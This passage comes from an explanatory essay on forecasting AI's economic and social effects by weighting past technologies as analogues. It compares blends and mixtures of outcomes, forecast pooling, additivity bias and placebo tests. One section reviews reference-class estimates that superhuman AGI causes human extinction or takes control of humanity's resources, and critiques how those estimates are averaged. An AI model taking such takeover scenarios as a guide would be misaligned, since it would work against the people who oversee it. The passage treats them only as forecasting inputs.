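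Fernandez and Barnes also compared their method with four physical models started from the observed state of the climate, using 70 analogues against 70 model runs for 1994 to 2018. The analogues did about as well as the models overall and needed far less computing. All the scores for recent decades look flattering because they are measured against the previous 30 years, which are a poor forecast in a warming climate and easy to beat.

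Analogues now also compete with machine learning in everyday weather forecasting. Several learned models rival conventional physical models at forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, according to *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025), and researchers are extending them to whole seasons. These models also learn from past weather, but they learn how one state of the weather turns into the next and don't need to find a past day that resembles today.

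### What made the successes possible

All these methods compare a physical system with its own past. The Pacific had the same coastlines, winds and water in 1987 and 2003, so a difference in temperature meant the same thing in both years. Electricity and the internet are different systems, so a number such as "share of households" may measure different things in each.

The laws that govern the system also stayed the same. Climate scientists have tested the limits of this condition by using past warm periods as analogues for a world warmed by greenhouse gases. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, has reviewed this approach. Earlier warm periods had other causes, so rainfall or winds may respond differently this time, even if the average temperature is the same. People, firms and governments also change how they respond to new technologies, partly because they remember earlier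 ones, so comparing AI with older technologies has the same problem.

Forecasters also had many past weather states, or physical models that could generate more. Nobody has a simulator of technological history nearly as trustworthy as a climate model. With ten past technologies and the tolerance used in the table of waiting times, the chance that at least one matches AI is 65% on a single attribute, about 10% on two independent attributes, and 1% on three. Combining technologies avoids the need for a single match, but the evidence for any set of weights still comes from ten cases.

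Weather forecasters find out quickly when they are wrong. Van den Dool knew within a year or so that his method had mishandled the warm event of 2002, and he could test any change on more than four decades of past seasons. Someone who weights past technologies to predict AI's effect on economic growth over the next 20 years must wait 20 years for the first complete result.

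## Should the past cases be averaged or kept as separate possibilities?

Constructed analogues merge past weather into one forecast, while AtmoSwing's rainfall method treats each similar day as a separate possibility. A forecaster who compares AI with past technologies has the same choice, because a weight of one half on electricity can mean two things. If it means that AI is half like electricity, she averages electricity's outcome with the other donors' outcomes. If it means that AI has a 50% chance of turning out like electricity, she keeps the outcomes separate in a *mixture*, a probability distribution in which each donor's outcome has its own probability.

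Synthetic control finds weights for averaging cases into a blend. Austria's 42% weight helps the German blend match West Germany's attributes, but it doesn't mean West Germany had a 42% chance of turning out like Austria. A forecaster who wants to keep the past cases as separate possibilities can't simply reuse those weights as probabilities.

### Ten years or forty

Suppose AI resembles two past technologies equally. One took 10 years to spread through the economy and the other took 40 (the numbers are invented). A forecaster therefore gives each a weight of one half. She thinks a technology just like either of them could spread a little faster or slower, so she describes each with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 2 years.

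The simplest blend averages the two outcomes and treats their errors as independent. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the forecast is 25 years with a standard deviation of only 1.4.

She could also average the quantiles. A quantile is the value an outcome has a given chance of falling below. The 10% quantiles are 7.4 and 37.4 years, which average 22.4, and the 90% quantiles are 12.6 and 42.6, which average 27.6. Averaging at every level gives a bell curve centered on 25 years with a standard deviation of 2. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains that this curve is wider than the first blend because averaging quantiles amounts to averaging perfectly correlated outcomes. If one technology runs late, the other does too, so their deviations don't cancel.

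For the mixture, she in effect picks one of the two technologies with equal probability and then draws an outcome from that technology's bell curve. The mean is still 25 years, but the standard deviation is 15.1 years, and the distribution has two peaks with almost no probability between them.

| Method | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Chance of less than 15 years | Chance of 20 to 30 years |
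|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of independent outcomes | 25 | 1.4 | under 1 in a billion | 99.96% |
| Average of quantiles | 25 | 2 | under 1 in a million | 98.8% |
| Mixture | 25 | 15.1 | 49.7% | under 1 in a million |

Some decisions are the same under all three methods. If a firm has to pay $1 million a year until AI has spread, its expected bill is $25 million in every row, because it depends only on the mean.

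Choosing the mixture over a blend can reverse a decision that depends on a deadline. Suppose a government can start retraining workers now for $1 billion or put it off for 15 years. If AI spread before the retraining began, it would do $10 billion of damage. Waiting carries almost no risk under either blend, but under the mixture it has an expected cost of nearly $5 billion, which means the government should start now.

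The methods also differ in what the government would learn by waiting. If AI still hasn't spread after 15 years, the expected remaining wait under the blends is about 10 years. Under the mixture, the fast case is almost ruled out by then, so the expected wait is about 25 years, the same as at the start. A plan that includes a review in year 15 is therefore much more valuable under the mixture.

### Where the extra spread comes from

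If donor $j$ has weight $w_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and $\mu$ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\sum_j w_j\sigma_j^2+\sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\mu)^2 .$$

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a guide to combining epidemic forecasts. The first term is the uncertainty within each case, and the second is the difference between cases. In the example they are 4 and 15² = 225, for a total variance of 229. About 98% of that variance comes from not knowing which technology AI will follow, so better data on either technology would hardly narrow the forecast.

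Averaging quantiles leaves out the second term. Cooke proves that the variance of the result never exceeds the average of the separate variances and doesn't depend on how far apart the means are. If the slower technology had taken 400 years instead of 40, the forecast would be 205 years, and its standard deviation would still be 2 years.

### What research on pooling forecasts found

Statisticians have mostly studied this choice for combining several experts' or models' forecasts of the same quantity. They call a mixture a linear pool, or an average of probabilities, because it averages the forecasts' probabilities that the event will have happened by any given date.

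Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the average of probabilities and the average of quantiles have the same mean, but the average of quantiles always has the lower variance. They also found that the average of quantiles did better on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, both when the average of probabilities was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

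A theorem helps to explain why a mixture can do badly. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the truth falls inside her 90% ranges 90% of the time. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) cites Stephen Hora's proof from 2004 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. (The exception is when the forecasts are identical.)

For example, suppose a company's sales are the sum of home sales and foreign sales, which vary independently with a standard deviation of $1 million each. One forecaster knows the home figure and another knows the foreign figure. Each gives a calibrated forecast with a standard deviation of $1 million, because she doesn't know the other figure. The average of their central forecasts typically misses by about $0.7 million, because it uses what both of them know. Averaging their quantiles gives a distribution with a standard deviation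 of $1 million, which is already too wide. The mixture's standard deviation is typically about $1.2 million, because the forecasters' disagreement adds to its spread.

The theorem also applies to forecasts of how long something will take, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) study pools that reshape the combined distribution to correct its excess width. But fitting such a correction requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which a forecaster of AI's long-run effects doesn't have.

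Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, also object to treating disagreement as uncertainty. If disagreement doesn't help predict how large the errors will be, including it only distorts the forecast. Their proposed pool ignores disagreement and gave better forecasts in simulations and several applications, sometimes by a clear margin. But whether disagreement helps predict the size of errors depends on the subject, and it did help among van den Dool's small-area weather analogues.

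Cooke's evidence, unlike Lichtendahl and colleagues', favors averaging probabilities over averaging quantiles. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave probability ranges for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values were known. Only 26% of the experts passed a test of calibration at the usual 5% level. The average of quantiles failed this test in 28 of the 49 studies, while the average of probabilities failed in only 2. The average of quantiles gave narrower ranges, but the true value fell outside them too often.

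These findings are compatible because they depend on how good the individual forecasts are. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Hora also showed that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when the members are overconfident. Epidemic forecasts follow a similar pattern. Shandross and colleagues report that linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts, but that a linear pool that discards the most extreme values did best for longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident.

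Forecasts of AI based on single past technologies are extremely overconfident. For example, "10 years, give or take 2" and "40 years, give or take 2" can't both be calibrated, because the gap between them would then have a standard deviation of at most 4 years, and a gap of 30 years would practically never occur. The proof that mixtures of calibrated forecasts are too wide therefore gives little reason to reject a mixture here.

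### Differences of degree and of kind

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing how to combine forecasts based on why they differ. The forecaster should average them if they are noisy estimates of the same thing, but keep them separate if they describe different possible futures.

They tested this by simulating a disease outbreak among 1,000 people. Their four models disagreed about how fast the disease spreads and whether immunity wears off. If immunity wears off, the disease can either die out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases over the year, or persist, with 1,500 to 2,000. If immunity lasts, there can't be more than 1,000 cases. The average of quantiles had a peak between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between the two ranges. The mixture scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

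Immunity hardly mattered for the number of cases in the worst week, because that week comes before immunity has had time to wear off. For this question, the models differed mainly in how fast the disease spreads, and the average of quantiles scored better on 54% of outcomes, or 71% when the true speed was the average of the models' speeds. The best way to combine the same four models therefore depended on the question. The same may be true of technologies, where a forecaster could reasonably blend the donors' price declines but keep their effects on employment separate.

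A blend is also the right choice for interpolating. Cooke gives the example of a pollutant drifting downwind. Experts estimate how widely it will have spread at 10 km and 20 km, with more uncertainty at 20 km, and someone needs an estimate for 15 km. Mixing the two distributions can give more uncertainty at 15 km than at 20 km, which makes no sense. Averaging their quantiles avoids this.

The blend of 10 and 40 years is reasonable on the same grounds if AI lies between the two technologies on whatever determines how fast they spread. Suppose the time a technology takes to spread rises roughly linearly with the amount of new equipment it requires, and AI requires an amount halfway between the two. Then 25 years is a sensible forecast, even though neither technology took 25 years.

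But suppose the speed depends on whether firms must reorganize before the technology pays off, and nobody yet knows whether AI requires this. If it doesn't, AI takes about 10 years, and if it does, about 40. Averaging the two gives 25 years, which is wrong either way. A forecaster should use a mixture when she can name a discovery that would make her put all the weight on one donor.

In *Distributional synthetic controls*, Gunsilius (2020) gives an example that favors averaging. He extends synthetic control from averages to whole distributions, such as the incomes of everyone in a state. Four donors have narrow bell curves around −4, −2, 2 and 4, and the target has an equally narrow one around 0. Averaging the donors' quantiles with equal weights reproduces the target exactly, while mixing their distributions gives four peaks, none at 0. Researchers using his method can check this fit because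 they observe the target's distribution before the event. Nobody has observed AI's long-run outcome, so a forecaster can't check in the same way whether it lies between the outcomes of past technologies.

Averaging fails when the outcomes are categories. *disco*, a guide to software for this method (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2025), recommends mixtures for such outcomes because an average of quantiles can fall between two categories. For example, a technology either comes under an international treaty or it doesn't, so averaging nuclear weapons with the internet would give a meaningless value between the two. A mixture would give the probability of a treaty.

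Howerton and colleagues warn that using a mixture where a blend is right exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may prompt needlessly drastic action, while using a blend where a mixture is right leaves people unprepared. They suggest working out the best decision under several rules. If every rule leads to the same decision, the choice of rule doesn't matter.

### Pooling reference classes for AI catastrophe

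In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used reference classes to make starting estimates of the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it might come to control. Superhuman AGI means AI that outperforms people across most kinds of thinking. His reference classes were newly dominant species, known extinction threats (such as asteroids), governments and corporations, past inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products.

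Within each class, he collected several estimates and averaged them with subjective weights. He started from equal weights, lowered them for estimates that largely repeated each other, and occasionally adjusted them when he saw a strong case for it. Across classes, he gave the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest.

Each time, he reported both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds. The second is found by multiplying the odds together, taking the appropriate root and converting the result back to a probability. For the class of newly dominant species, the same estimates of the probability of extinction within 50 years give an arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.524%, a nearly thirteenfold difference.

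Three of the raw estimates in this class show why. The first is 50%, because about half of all large animal species (megafauna) died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divides that 50% by the eight species of great ape, because he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the three is 18.8%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.0%. The largest estimate accounts for most of the arithmetic mean, while very small estimates pull the geometric mean down.

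A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-smallest value. The geometric mean depends heavily on the replacement. If we add a zero to the three estimates and replace it with 0.11%, the geometric mean drops to 1.7%. If we replace it with 0.01%, the geometric mean drops to 0.9%. The arithmetic mean is about 14% in both cases.

For a yes-or-no event, mixing forecasts is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, but the essay recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. The 5.5% figure is correct if one of the two is right and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are estimating the same odds and are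 as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Freitas-Groff's three estimates all use the same count of extinct animals. They differ in whether they group AGI with humans, great apes or primates generally. Because the difference is about which case applies, the arithmetic mean is the better summary. The result still depends on how much weight each grouping deserves, which the animal data can't determine.

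The gap between the averages is even larger when he combines all the classes. The chance of extinction within 50 years is 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.032% by the geometric mean, more than a hundredfold difference. His overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the share of resources that AGI would control, his range is 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%.

Past inventions are the class closest to a composite analogue. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so any weighted average of their outcomes gives a probability of zero. Freitas-Groff gets a positive figure by adding a prior that counts as half an extinction and half a non-extinction. With 49 inventions and no extinctions, that prior would give 0.5/50, or 1%. His average for this class is 3.94%, and he acknowledges that it depends heavily on the prior.

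He describes the exercise as rough and non-academic, says it required many subjective judgements, and invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. Some of the arithmetic also needs checking. His geometric mean for existing AI systems is 0.139%, but the highest estimate in that class is 0.104%, and an average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged.

### A mixture of blends

A forecaster may believe that AI lies somewhere between the 10-year and 40-year technologies without knowing where. She can then make several blends with different weights and give each a probability. If the slower technology's share is $w$, the blend predicts $10+30w$ years. With quantile averaging inside each blend, the variance of the whole forecast is

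$$4+900\,\text{Var}(w).$$

| What she believes about the slower technology's share | Standard deviation of the forecast (years) |
|---|---|
| It is exactly one half | 2 |
| It is a quarter, a half or three quarters, equally likely | 6.4 |
| Any share from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 8.9 |
| It is either 0 or 1, equally likely | 15.1 |

The top row is the blend from earlier and the bottom row is the mixture, but a forecaster can also choose something in between. The mean is 25 years in every row.

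With more donors, the forecaster can first group them by the assumption about AI that would make them relevant. Howerton and colleagues suggest that one rule may be needed for combining forecasts that share an assumption and another for combining the groups. For example, she could blend technologies that spread without much reorganization, separately blend those that required it, and assign each blend a probability. Grouping also stops near-duplicates such as the telegraph and the telephone from counting twice, as they would in a simple mixture with equal probabilities.

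Bayesian donor selection automatically produces a similar forecast. It blends the donors within each set and keeps the sets as separate possibilities, weighted by probability. With so few past technologies, though, the result would depend heavily on her prior beliefs.

A mixture of blends is still limited by the convex hull, so any mixture of blends of these two technologies assigns almost no probability to 5 years or 60 years. If the forecaster thinks AI might be unlike any of its predecessors, she has to add that as a separate possibility and choose its probability herself.

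## Do the attributes of technologies add up?

Blends and mixtures of blends both assume *additivity*, meaning that the outcome is linear in the attributes, or a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit of each attribute. The tenth unit of an attribute must add as much as the first, and an attribute's effect must not depend on the other attributes. Otherwise, a blend that matches the target's attributes may still predict its outcome incorrectly.

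Let $f(x)$ be the expected outcome of a case with attributes $x$. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of a weighted average into two parts:

$$f(X_1)-\sum_j w_jf(X_j)=\Big[f(X_1)-f\Big(\sum_j w_jX_j\Big)\Big]+\Big[f\Big(\sum_j w_jX_j\Big)-\sum_j w_jf(X_j)\Big].$$

The first bracket is extrapolation bias, which comes from failing to match the target's attributes. The second is interpolation bias, which can remain even when the match is perfect. Synthetic control keeps extrapolation bias small but does not reduce interpolation bias. Using only the closest donor avoids interpolation bias but may leave a lot of extrapolation bias.

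### Easy to get and very destructive

Suppose the harm a technology does equals its ease of access times its destructive power, with both measured from 0 to 1.

| | Ease of access | Destructive power | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Donor B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Even blend of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 (predicted) |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 (true) |

The blend matches the target's attributes exactly, but its prediction of harm is 64% too low. Donor A does little harm because it is weak, and donor B does little because few people can get it, but the target is neither that weak nor that hard to get.

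When two attributes multiply, the prediction of a perfectly matched blend differs from the truth by exactly the weighted covariance of those attributes among the donors:

$$\sum_j w_ja_jb_j-\Big(\sum_j w_ja_j\Big)\Big(\sum_j w_jb_j\Big).$$

Here the covariance is −0.16, because each donor is high on one attribute and low on the other. With donors at (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), it would be +0.16 and the blend would predict 0.41. A forecaster who suspects that two attributes multiply can therefore tell from the sign of her donors' covariance whether the blend will predict too high or too low.

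On a logarithmic scale, harm is the sum of access and power instead of their product. This removes the interpolation bias, but it puts the target outside the donors' convex hull. An even blend of the donors' logarithms corresponds to 0.3 on both attributes, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. Every blend of A and B on this scale has attributes that multiply to 0.09, while the target's multiply to 0.25. The forecast is still 0.09, but the forecaster can now see that the match is poor.

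A third donor at (0.9, 0.9) would bring the target back inside the hull. A blend of 46% of that donor and 27% each of A and B matches the target on the log scale and correctly predicts 0.25. But that donor would have to be a technology that is both widely available and hugely destructive, and someone worried about AI has no such precedent to use.

She could instead keep the original scale and add the product as a third attribute, which would also expose the mismatch. But she would need to know which attributes multiply, because six attributes form 15 pairs, too many for ten donors to match.

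### Averaging two S-curves

Growth over time causes a similar problem. Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. A common formula for this S-shaped curve is

$$A(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r(t-m)}},$$

where $A(t)$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year $t$, $m$ is the midpoint (the year in which half have adopted) and $r$ is the growth rate. Take two donors with a growth rate of 0.5 a year and midpoints at years 10 and 40.

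| Year | Fast donor | Slow donor | Average of the two curves | One curve with the average midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 7.6% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 0.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

The average hardly moves between years 20 and 30, although neither donor stalled halfway.

If AI lies between the donors, averaging their midpoints and growth rates makes more sense. This gives a single S-curve with its midpoint at year 25. Averaging the donors' log-odds gives the same curve here, because the log-odds of an S-curve form a straight line, $r(t-m)$.

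The two methods disagree when the growth rates differ. Suppose the fast donor's rate is 1 and the slow donor's is 0.25. Averaging the parameters still puts the midpoint at year 25, but averaging the log-odds puts it at year 16. Both forecasts are smooth S-curves, so the forecaster can't choose between them by shape. She has to decide whether the midpoint or the log-odds depends linearly on the attributes.

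### When a straight line is good enough

For states and countries, there is a good argument for additivity. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* that a state's smoking rate is an average over its residents. If people of the same type smoke equally in every state, the state's rate is the sum, over all types, of each type's share of the population times how much people of that type smoke. That sum is linear in the shares, however complicated the reasons why individuals smoke.

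The argument requires attributes that are shares of people, because averages can mislead. A state full of 40-year-olds has the same average age as one split evenly between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds, but if smoking peaks at 40, the two states' smoking rates differ. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, matching on such averages raised the error on later outcomes from 0.14 to 0.24, even though the fit to earlier outcomes was no worse. The method also failed when the outcome was a median instead of an average. With five donors, errors rose sharply once more than five types of people distinguished the target from the donors.

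This argument doesn't carry over easily to technologies. It assumes that places differ in who lives there and that people of the same type behave the same way everywhere. But when we compare the radio with the telephone, the households are much the same and the product differs. A forecaster could treat each technology as a bundle of uses, such as communication or routine office work, and assume that each use has the same effect whichever technology provides it. That assumption might work for labour saved in separate industries, but it fails if one use is worth more when the technology also provides another.

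Another defence is that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, which is one reason Abadie recommends similar donors. With a single attribute and an exact match, the blend's prediction exceeds the truth by about

$$\tfrac12 f''(X_1)\sum_j w_j(X_j-X_1)^2 ,$$

where $f''$ measures how sharply the outcome curves. (The result is negative if the curve bends downwards.) Halving every donor's distance from the target therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. If the donors in the harm example were at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the blend would predict 0.24 instead of 0.09. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) likewise finds that the bias grows with the weighted sum of the gaps between the target and each donor. This is the case for penalizing distant donors, as Abadie and L'Hour do.

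Tian (2023) argues in *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* that having close donors can matter more than staying inside the hull. In an example with one attribute, $X$, the outcome follows the S-curve $5/(1+e^{3-X})$. The target has $X = 5$, so its true outcome is 4.40.

| Donors' attribute values | Weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 3.93 | −0.47 |
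| 3 and 6 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 4.01 | −0.40 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 and −1 | 4.62 | +0.21 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 and 4 | 3.59 | −0.81 |

(Tian gives the first error as about 0.50. The last row is an addition to the example.) The third row has the smallest error even though the target lies outside the range of its donors, but only because the donors are close. In the last row the target is far beyond both donors, and the error is the largest in the table. If AI is far beyond all earlier technologies, a forecast that used negative weights would be in the same position as the last row.

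A better scale can also help, if the forecaster knows which one to use. *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (Curth, Poon and colleagues, 2023) studies the time until an event such as a death. Medical statisticians often assume that each attribute multiplies this time by some factor, which makes the logarithm of the time linear in the attributes. The same could be true of how long technologies take to spread. If so, and if the donors typically take 10 and 40 years and AI's attributes are halfway between theirs, AI would typically take 20 years, the geometric mean, rather than the 25 that an ordinary blend would predict.

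Averaging the logarithms gives 20 years, but if the forecaster wants the average time, this estimate tends to be too low, though the error is smaller than with ordinary averaging. Random variation in the logarithm raises the average time, because long delays add more years than short ones save, and blending cancels some of that variation. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the true average is 22.7 years, while the log blend gives 21.3 on average and the ordinary blend gives 28.3.

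Curth and colleagues tested both kinds of blend on 2,091 breast cancer patients who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy. They selected a group likely to live longer than average and predicted its survival from the other patients. The log blend did substantially worse than the ordinary one, perhaps because survival times didn't follow the assumed formula. When there were no close matches, ordinary blends predicted individual survival times better than the single closest patient did. But using the closest patient gave a more realistic spread of survival times, because blends put too many near the average.

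Kellogg and colleagues used data from before 1970 to predict income per head from 1970 to 1997 in 13 Spanish regions, treating each in turn as the target. The typical error averaged $289 for synthetic control, $496 for a simple average of the closest regions, and $261 for a weighted average of the two forecasts. Additivity therefore seems to hold fairly well among donors as similar as regions of one country.

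Even there, a close fit didn't guarantee a good forecast. Synthetic control matched Andalusia's income before 1970 to within $3, but its typical error afterwards was $501. The fit for Cantabria was looser, at $91, but the typical error afterwards was only $116.

### Do technologies have interacting attributes?

The history of electricity suggests an interaction between how widely a technology can be used and how much firms invest in adapting to it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor without changing anything else. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. A broadly useful technology has little effect without that kind of investment, and even heavy investment has little effect if the technology has few uses.

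Suppose the gain in productivity equals breadth of use times investment. In an invented example, one donor scores 0.9 on breadth and 0.8 on investment, and the other scores 0.1 and 0.2. An equal blend of the two matches a target that scores 0.5 on both, but it predicts a gain of 0.37 when the true gain is 0.25. The prediction is too high because the donor with broader use also attracted more investment. In the harm example, it was too low because the donor with more access had less power. The same weights could therefore overestimate AI's productivity gains and underestimate its harm.

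Secrecy and state control may also interact. A government that keeps a weapon secret can restrict materials, guard laboratories and prosecute people who leak. A company's secrets can get out when employees leave or rivals study its products. State involvement without secrecy may speed a technology's spread, as when the American military funded the openly documented network that preceded the internet. If the two do interact this way, secrecy delays a technology much more when a state enforces it, and a forecast can't accurately add the same delay for secrecy in both cases.

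With yes-or-no attributes, an exact match prevents this bias. If AI counts as secret and privately controlled, a blend can match it exactly only if every donor in the blend is also secret and privately controlled. But three yes-or-no attributes create eight combinations, so a pool of ten donors has only about one for each. The interaction can bias the forecast again if the forecaster accepts an inexact match or scores secrecy by degrees.

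These histories make interactions plausible, but they don't show how large the interactions are. Nuclear weapons were secret and state-controlled, but they also needed rare materials and had few civilian uses. One case can't show how much each of these factors slowed their spread.

### Methods that allow for curves

Tian proposes a version of synthetic control for nonlinear outcomes. It allows negative weights, but penalizes weight on distant donors and weight concentrated on a few donors. In simulations with 25 donors and 15 periods, its average bias was 0.92, compared with 1.99 for standard synthetic control. Most of this gain had little to do with nonlinearity. The improvement was just as large when the outcome was linear (0.99 against 2.17), and a version that ignored the donors' distances did almost as well on the nonlinear data (0.94).

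Tian's proof that the bias eventually disappears requires far more data than technologies provide. It assumes that some donors nearly match the target, that the blend uses only the nearest donors, and that the number of donors grows much faster than the number of periods. It also assumes that the outcome always rises, or always falls, with an underlying linear score, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a treaty is signed.

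*Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* replaces fixed weights with multipliers that depend on the target's current state. In its simplest form, the model is

$$dY_1=\sum_j f_j(Y_1)\,dY_j .$$

A small change in donor $j$ changes the target by $f_j(Y_1)$ times as much. If these multipliers are constant, they are ordinary fixed weights applied to changes. If they vary, a donor's growth can count for less as the target nears saturation, as an S-curve requires. A neural network learns the multipliers from the target's history. Smooth curves fill the gaps between observations, so the donors' records don't need to cover the same dates.

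On simulated data from one of Lorenz's chaotic weather models, the error was 0.048, compared with 0.052 for standard synthetic control. With 70% of the observations missing, the errors were 0.049 and 0.055. These gains are small, and the method needs many observations of each path, so four yearly figures for AI are too few to train it. Its inventors acknowledge that the nonlinear version is typically biased, because training can settle on different solutions.

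Ding and Toulis (2020), in *Dynamical Systems Theory for Causal Inference with Application to Synthetic Control Methods*, keep fixed weights but screen the donors first, because two series can move together for years and then in opposite directions. For each moment in one series, they find the other moments with the most similar recent history, then check how well those moments predict the second series. Weather forecasters search for analogues in the same way, but Ding and Toulis use the search to test whether two series belong to the same system.

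To show the danger of skipping this step, they took nine unemployment series, shifted them to resemble cigarette sales, and added them to the donor pool for California's tobacco programme. One received 30% of the weight, and the estimated effect changed from 19 fewer packs per person to 8 more. The size of that change was built in, because they also lowered the added series by 90 units after 1989, and 30% of 90 is 27, the whole change in the estimate. The demonstration still shows that an irrelevant donor can receive weight because it fits well. The screening works best on systems that keep returning to similar states, but a technology usually spreads only once.

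### Checking additivity with donors alone

A forecaster can test additivity without knowing AI's outcome. If two blends of different donors have the same attributes, additivity implies they have the same outcome, apart from noise. In the harm example, an even blend of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has the same attributes as an even blend of (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). But their outcomes are 0.09 and 0.41, so additivity fails.

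A logarithmic scale passes the same check. If she takes logarithms of the attributes and the outcomes, the two blends still match each other, and both now give 0.09.

This check works even when no donor's attributes can be matched by a mix of the others. Radon's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that any $k+2$ donors with $k$ attributes can be split into two groups so that some weighted mix of one has the same attributes as some weighted mix of the other. With six attributes, eight donors are enough for one check, and ten allow three independent checks.

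Three checks are enough to reveal a gross failure but not to choose among many scales, because some scale will pass by luck. When each blend is an even mix of two donors, the difference between the blends is as noisy as a single donor's outcome. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.32 could easily be chance. A failed check might also mean that the forecaster left out an important attribute.

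She can also predict each donor from the rest, which is how Tian and Curth et al. set their penalties. She can then check whether adding a product, such as access times power, reduces the errors. But with ten donors and six attributes, most donors will lie outside the hull of the others. Their errors will then combine extrapolation and interpolation bias, so a large error alone won't show that the attributes fail to add up.

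## How uncertain is a forecast built from one new case and a few donors?

A forecast can miss badly even if the attributes add up, so it also needs a margin of error. Suppose two older technologies spread almost identically for four years and then diverged.

| Share of households using it | Years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 1%, 3%, 6% | 10% | 80% |
| Technology B | 1%, 3%, 6% | 12% | 40% |
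| AI, according to a survey | 1%, 3%, 6% | 10.8% | ? |

A mix of 60% A and 40% B matches AI's record exactly and predicts 64% for year 10. Now suppose the true figure turns out to be 47%. The miss of 17 points could have three parts:

- **Wrong weights (4 points).** The survey was slightly off, and AI's true share in year 4 was 11%. That would have given equal weights and a forecast of 60%.
- **A changed relation (8 points).** After year 4, AI began to behave more like B. Weights of 30% and 70% would have described it better and given 52%.
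- **AI's own shock (5 points).** A restrictive new law, say, slowed AI and had no counterpart in the history of A or B.

In symbols, the miss is

$$Y_1-\sum_j \hat w_jY_j=\sum_j(w_j-\hat w_j)Y_j+\sum_j(w'_j-w_j)Y_j+u ,$$

where $\hat w_j$ are the estimated weights, $w_j$ the weights that perfect early data would have given, $w'_j$ the weights that describe AI in year 10, and $u$ AI's own shock.

The forecaster's choice of donors and attributes is a fourth source of error. The formula has no separate term for it because the choice determines the formula's inputs. It can matter more than the other three sources, as it did in Wang and Eck's forecast of volatility after the 2016 election.

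### Placebo tests

The oldest check on synthetic control is the placebo test, which treats each donor in turn as if it were the target. For the German study, this means computing 17 weighted mixes, one for each country, as if each had reunified in 1990. None of the 16 donors reunified, so any gap that opens after 1990 between a donor and its mix is the method's error.

Some donors' mixes fit badly even before the event. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller therefore divide each country's typical miss after the event by its typical miss before it. If $r_j$ is this ratio for case $j$, and the target is case 1, the p-value is the share of cases with a ratio at least as large as the target's:

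$$p=\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\mathbf 1\{r_j\ge r_1\}.$$

The count always includes the target, so with $J$ donors the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(J+1)$. With 16 donors the minimum is 0.059, so no effect of reunification, however large, could have passed the usual 5% test. With 5 donors the minimum is 0.17. In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) calculate a p-value of 0.026 for California's tobacco programme, the lowest possible with 38 donor states. Researchers often discard donors whose mixes fit badly before the event, which raises the minimum.

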